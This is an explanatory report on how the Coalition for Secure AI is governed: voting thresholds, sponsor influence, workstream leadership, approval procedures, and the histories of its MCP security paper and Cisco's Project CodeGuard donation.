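If CoSAI's nine Premier Sponsors all voted no, they could not block a measure that needs a Special Majority by themselves, because 27 of the other 31 voters could still pass it. They could block it if five of the others also failed to vote. On a large board, some sponsors will probably miss any given ballot, so the Premier Sponsors have more blocking power than their number suggests. The same is true of any other nine members who vote together.

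With 44 voters, as on the November page, a Full Majority needs 23 yes votes, and a Special Majority needs 30 and allows at most 11 no votes. These thresholds stay the same if the TSC's representative brings the total to 45. The ten AI developers would be two short of the twelve no votes that guarantee blocking a Special Majority. The eighteen security vendors could block one, but they would need five allies to reach a Full Majority. The companies together could pass anything without votes from universities or nonprofits.

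In practice, these groups are unlikely to vote as blocs. Security vendors compete with each other, and so do AI developers.

OASIS also has rules against manipulating a ballot. An electronic ballot outside a meeting must stay open for at least seven days, and voters can change their votes until it closes. Nobody may vote by proxy. OASIS staff run every Special Majority Vote by electronic ballot.

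### Do companies have too much control?

There seems to be little published criticism of company control at CoSAI in particular, and so no detailed reply from CoSAI. The obvious objection is that companies are writing the guidance that customers and regulators may later use to judge them. For instance, a model developer might prefer a paper that leaves most of the work to its customers, and model developers are strongest on the TSC, which makes the technical decisions.

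Two donations show a milder form of influence. OASIS announced in September 2025 that Google had given CoSAI material from its Secure AI Framework. LaBianca, who co-chaired the PGB until some time in 2026, was responsible for that framework at Google. Cisco donated Project CodeGuard in February 2026, while its employee Santos was a co-chair.

Nothing suggests that either man acted improperly, and anyone can now use and change the work both companies donated. But a group that starts from a company's framework will probably keep many of that company's assumptions. Neither the Open Project Rules nor CoSAI's document for the TSC requires members to abstain when a decision concerns their own employer's donation.

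Outsiders can read the drafts, object to them and propose changes without paying. No company has more than one vote on the PGB in its own name, and rivals such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have good reason to resist a paper that favours a competitor. These checks protect readers well against a single dominant company, but less well where the companies' interests coincide, as they might on how much responsibility for security a developer should accept.

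Outsiders cannot easily judge how the PGB handles such questions. CoSAI keeps the TSC's minutes in a public GitHub repository. It directs readers to the charter and the list of PGB members on the front page of its main administrative repository, but does not mention PGB minutes there. OASIS requires public notes of PGB meetings, so the notes may well be elsewhere.

Some sponsors have had people on the OASIS board since CoSAI's first months, which may limit its ability to act as a check on them. According to OASIS board minutes (2024), the eleven directors in October 2024 included Omar Santos, Daniel Rohrer of NVIDIA, Daniel Riedel of GenLab and Jay White of Microsoft, all of whom have also served on CoSAI's PGB. Santos appears to have left the board in July 2025, when OASIS thanked a departing director named Omar, but his CoSAI biography still described him as a director in November 2026.

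## How are workstreams created, led and brought to an approved publication?

The PGB decides which workstreams to create and sets their scope. The TSC then sets a roadmap in coordination with the PGB, and each workstream's leads run the work from day to day. CoSAI's governance document for the TSC and the workstreams also lets contributors propose changes to their workstream's scope and deliverables. These proposals go to the TSC, but it is unclear whether the TSC can accept one without asking the PGB, which set the scope.

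### The four workstreams

CoSAI has four workstreams:

- Workstream 1, Software Supply Chain Security for AI Systems, works on ways to record and check where an AI model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it.
- Workstream 2, Preparing Defenders for a Changing Cybersecurity Landscape, advises security teams on the investments and techniques they need as attackers and businesses take up AI.
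- Workstream 3, AI Security Risk Governance, is writing a list of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard that organisations can use to assess their own AI products.
- Workstream 4, Secure Design Patterns for Agentic Systems, develops threat models and secure designs for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with some independence.

The founders wrote the first three workstreams into the charter, and the TSC started them in October 2024. In the charter, CoSAI called Workstream 3 "AI Security and Privacy Governance" and wanted it to help companies manage both the privacy and the security of their AI products. By the time the TSC started it, the name was "AI Risk Governance", and CoSAI's current description of it does not mention privacy.

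OASIS Open announced Workstream 4 on 26 June 2025 but did not say which body had voted for it. The charter's scope was already broad enough to cover AI agents.

CoSAI does not seem to have added a fifth workstream. In its review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) counted four, and its list of GitHub repositories in June 2026 had none for a fifth. It has instead created smaller groups within the existing workstreams, and calls most of these groups Special Interest Groups (SIGs). Workstream 2 has one SIG on telemetry and one on "zero trust", a security approach in which no user or device is trusted by default. Workstream 3 has three, which cover the Risk Map, AI-assisted coding, and shared responsibility and compliance. Workstream 4 has a SIG on the development of agents and two other groups, one on agents' credentials and one on agents that handle several kinds of media.

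CoSAI's governance document has no rules for SIGs, so it is unclear who can create one or choose its leader. Choosing between a SIG and a workstream also affects the balance of votes on the TSC, because only a new workstream makes room for another outsider.

### Who leads them

The TSC chooses a workstream's leads by lazy consensus when the workstream starts, and reconfirms them every year. Leads do not have to work for a sponsor. They set meeting agendas, take minutes, manage the workstream's repositories and report to the TSC. They should also serve as maintainers, who help decide which changes go into a draft.

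In June 2025, OASIS Open named Matt Maloney of Cohere and Andre Elizondo of Wiz as leads of Workstream 1, and Ian Molloy of IBM and Sarah Novotny, an independent consultant, as leads of Workstream 4. An undated copy of CoSAI's repository page for Workstream 2 lists Josiah Hagen of Trend Micro and Vinay Bansal of Cisco as leads. OASIS Open's June 2025 announcement did not name the leads of Workstream 3. Some of the named leads may have changed, because at least one annual reconfirmation has come due since that announcement.

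Five of these six people worked for companies, and each company was a Premier Sponsor or a founder of CoSAI, the two groups with a right to a TSC seat. Novotny shows that an outsider can lead a workstream in practice. But the companies that choose most of the TSC's members also supply most of the known leads, perhaps because they can spare staff for the work.

### What an outsider can do

Anyone can subscribe to a workstream's public mailing list. CoSAI's program managers then add the subscriber to the workstream's meetings, usually held every week or two, according to *Onboarding information for new Workstream members*. An outsider can also raise an issue on GitHub or, after signing a contributor license agreement (CLA), submit a pull request (a proposed change to a file).

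CoSAI keeps some drafts in Google Drive. People who join a workstream can read them, but only those who have signed the CLA can edit them. This seems at odds with OASIS's rule that all of a project's tools must be publicly visible. Anyone can join a workstream, so the barrier is low, but someone who only wants to follow a draft's changes may have to join first.

An outsider who contributes regularly can become a maintainer. CoSAI's FAQ says in one answer that the PGB appoints maintainers and in another that the TSC does. The OASIS handbook says the PGB appoints them, and OASIS rules let the PGB remove a maintainer who does not do the work. The TSC decides how many maintainers must agree before a change goes into a workstream's main draft.

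Even an outside lead or maintainer loses influence over a paper when it leaves the workstream, because neither role carries a vote on the TSC or the PGB. Contributors also have no formal veto inside the workstream. CoSAI expects the leads to secure agreement among contributors before asking for approval, but it does not define agreement or require a vote.

OWASP was the first outside group offered a TSC seat. Van der Veer (2025) wrote to OWASP's leaders on 21 March 2025 that the PGB had just agreed unanimously to invite OWASP to send a representative. The TSC therefore had no members from outside the sponsors for at least its first five months.

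### From draft to approved release

CoSAI's governance document sets out these steps for a paper that a workstream wants approved as an official release:

1. The leads secure agreement among the workstream's contributors.
2. The leads ask the TSC and the PGB to review the paper at the same time, over five days.
3. The TSC approves it by a Full Majority Vote.
4. The TSC asks the PGB for approval, and the PGB holds a call for consensus lasting three to five days.

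At the last step, "a specified majority vote may be requested", but CoSAI does not say who may request it or which majority would apply. It also does not define a call for consensus. The term often means the same as lazy consensus, but CoSAI excludes lazy consensus from decisions to finalise a workstream's deliverable. PGB members may have to state their agreement, or CoSAI may have meant the exclusion to apply only to the workstream and the TSC.

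The TSC and the PGB get only five days to review a whole technical paper, while contributors may get seven working days to comment on one major change to a draft. Many TSC members will already know the paper, because CoSAI expects each of them to be involved in at least one workstream. It doesn't expect this of PGB members, who may be reading the paper for the first time.

### The fourteen days' notice

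OASIS requires a project to notify all its contributors at least fourteen days before the PGB starts a vote or consensus call on a release. CoSAI's governance document does not mention this notice. The five-day review does not replace it, because the leads send the review request only to the TSC and the PGB.

Suppose that the leads ask for a review on 1 March and the TSC votes in a meeting as soon as the review ends. The fastest possible timetable would be:

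| Step | CoSAI's steps alone | With notice sent on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Leads request the review | 1 March | 1 March |
| Review ends and the TSC votes | 6 March | 6 March |
| PGB opens its call for consensus | 7 March | 15 March |
| PGB's call closes | 10 to 12 March | 18 to 20 March |

The two sets of requirements are compatible if somebody sends the notice early enough. The leads or OASIS staff could send it when the leads ask for the review, or even while contributors are still making final edits. But CoSAI's published documents do not show who sends the notice, or whether anyone does. The Open Project Rules take precedence, so CoSAI has to wait the fourteen days even though its own procedure omits this wait.

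It is also unclear whether CoSAI always follows its own approval sequence. According to CoSAI (2025), the TSC first approved its principles for designing secure AI agents on 14 July 2025. *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership* (2026), CoSAI's list of its publications, dates the announcement to 16 July. Even the shortest PGB call for consensus takes longer than the two days between the TSC's vote and the announcement.

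There are a few innocent explanations. The PGB may have approved the principles earlier, or CoSAI may have added the current sequence when it revised its governance document in October 2025. CoSAI may also have treated the principles as a statement by the TSC rather than an official release. CoSAI's page for the TSC's repository somewhat supports the last explanation, because it describes the principles as an "organization level" document that the TSC approved and does not mention the PGB. If that is right, the principles do not have the formal status of a release, because OASIS does not let the PGB delegate approval of releases.

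### How the Model Context Protocol paper came out

CoSAI's paper on the security of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows how long a publication can take. Workstream 4 wrote it, and some of its history is public:

- **26 June 2025:** OASIS Open announced the launch of Workstream 4.
- **16 September 2025:** Molloy, one of the workstream's leads, published a summary of the paper with Dean Wampler of IBM and the AI Alliance.
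- **20 January 2026:** CoSAI published a practical guide to MCP security on its website.
- **27 January 2026:** OASIS Open issued a press release about the paper.

Molloy and Wampler's summary in *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) suggests that a fairly complete version of the paper existed less than three months after the workstream's launch, unless they revised the summary later. Another four months passed before OASIS Open announced the paper in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026). It is unclear how much of that time was spent on review, further writing or waiting for a good moment to announce it.

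The dates of the two approvals are also unclear. The TSC's minutes are the natural place to look for its vote. Press release dates are a poor guide to approval dates, because OASIS sometimes announces papers well after CoSAI puts them online. For example, CoSAI dates its publication on signing machine-learning models to 29 September 2025 and its framework for responding to AI incidents to 30 October, but OASIS announced both on 18 November, in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

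Anthropic created MCP and supplies one of the TSC's two co-chairs. There is no sign that it tried to soften the paper, and its engineers presumably know the protocol's weaknesses better than most people. Still, the TSC has to approve papers about its members' own technology, which would be hard to avoid in a field this small.

CoSAI's charter promised survey papers by the end of the fourth quarter, presumably of 2024, but OASIS Open did not announce the first, on risks in the AI supply chain, until June 2025. CoSAI has published faster since then, with six major publications between September 2025 and May 2026. It has also planned a second version of its MCP guidance, which makes sense because the protocol is still changing.

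### Cisco's donation of Project CodeGuard

A sponsor can also contribute a finished tool, as Cisco did when it donated Project CodeGuard to CoSAI in February 2026. CodeGuard, which Cisco built for its own developers, is a set of written rules and skills that AI coding agents can load while they work. Some rules are always active, such as one against putting passwords directly into code. Agents use the skills only when needed, for example to check a security certificate.

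It is unclear who approved the donation. OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026) names the workstream that would develop the tool but does not report a decision by the PGB or the TSC. *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI* (Santos, 2026) explains the reasons for the donation, including neutrality between coding platforms and "transparent, community-driven governance", but does not describe a vote. Cisco's own announcement does not identify who approved the donation either.

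Under OASIS's rules, a project needs the PGB's approval to open a new repository, unless the PGB has adopted a standing rule that lets the TSC or a maintainer do it. CodeGuard was among CoSAI's repositories by June 2026, so there was presumably at least one formal decision, made by the PGB or someone with delegated power. No one had to approve CodeGuard's content as a release at that stage, so the donation does not show that CoSAI's sponsors had examined and endorsed CodeGuard's rules.

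OASIS Open announced that a SIG in Workstream 3, presumably the one on AI-assisted coding, would develop CodeGuard further. Cisco promised that its engineers would keep contributing and predicted that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft would contribute too. How far CodeGuard becomes a shared project depends on whether those companies do. If Cisco's engineers keep writing most of the rules, Cisco will still largely determine the tool's direction despite having donated it.

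Google's donation took a similar path. According to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), the donation included the Risk Map, which now has its own SIG in Workstream 3. In early June 2026, the CodeGuard and Risk Map repositories had been updated within the past few days, but the workstream's own repository had not changed since 18 February. Update dates are a crude measure of activity, and CoSAI published a paper on shared responsibility for AI security in May. Still, much of Workstream 3's activity now seems to centre on tools that began at two sponsors.

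### The route to an OASIS Standard

An approved release is not a standard. To turn a piece of work into an OASIS Standard, CoSAI would have to take it through a longer series of steps:

1. The PGB gives fourteen days' notice and approves the work as a Project Specification Draft, by a vote or by consensus.
2. The PGB gives another fourteen days' notice, OASIS staff check that the document meets the requirements, and the PGB approves it as a Project Specification by a Special Majority Vote.
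3. At least three organisations or people provide a Statement of Use, a short declaration that they have successfully used or implemented the specification.
4. The PGB holds another Special Majority Vote to make the specification a candidate for OASIS Standard.
5. OASIS opens a public review lasting 60 days.
6. OASIS asks its members for their consent. If nobody objects, the specification becomes an OASIS Standard.

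The PGB must include at least two sponsors to take these decisions, which is not a problem for CoSAI. Time is a bigger obstacle, because the two notice periods, two seven-day electronic ballots and public review add up to 102 days, not counting the call for consent or the time to find three users. The process can take longer if the public review leads to changes.

No CoSAI work seems to have entered this process by mid-2026. CoSAI's review of its second year lists papers, frameworks and reports but no Project Specification, and its list of forthcoming work includes none. OASIS must publicly announce every specification draft that a project approves, so an attempt would be easy to spot.

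This is not surprising, because most of CoSAI's output is advice. A Statement of Use has to refer to a specification's conformance clauses, the precise requirements an implementer can meet or fail to meet. Such clauses are hard to write for a paper on how to think about the risks of AI agents. The OASIS handbook gives a software interface and a message format as examples of work that suits standardisation. CoSAI's work on signing models or on credentials for agents might eventually produce something similar.
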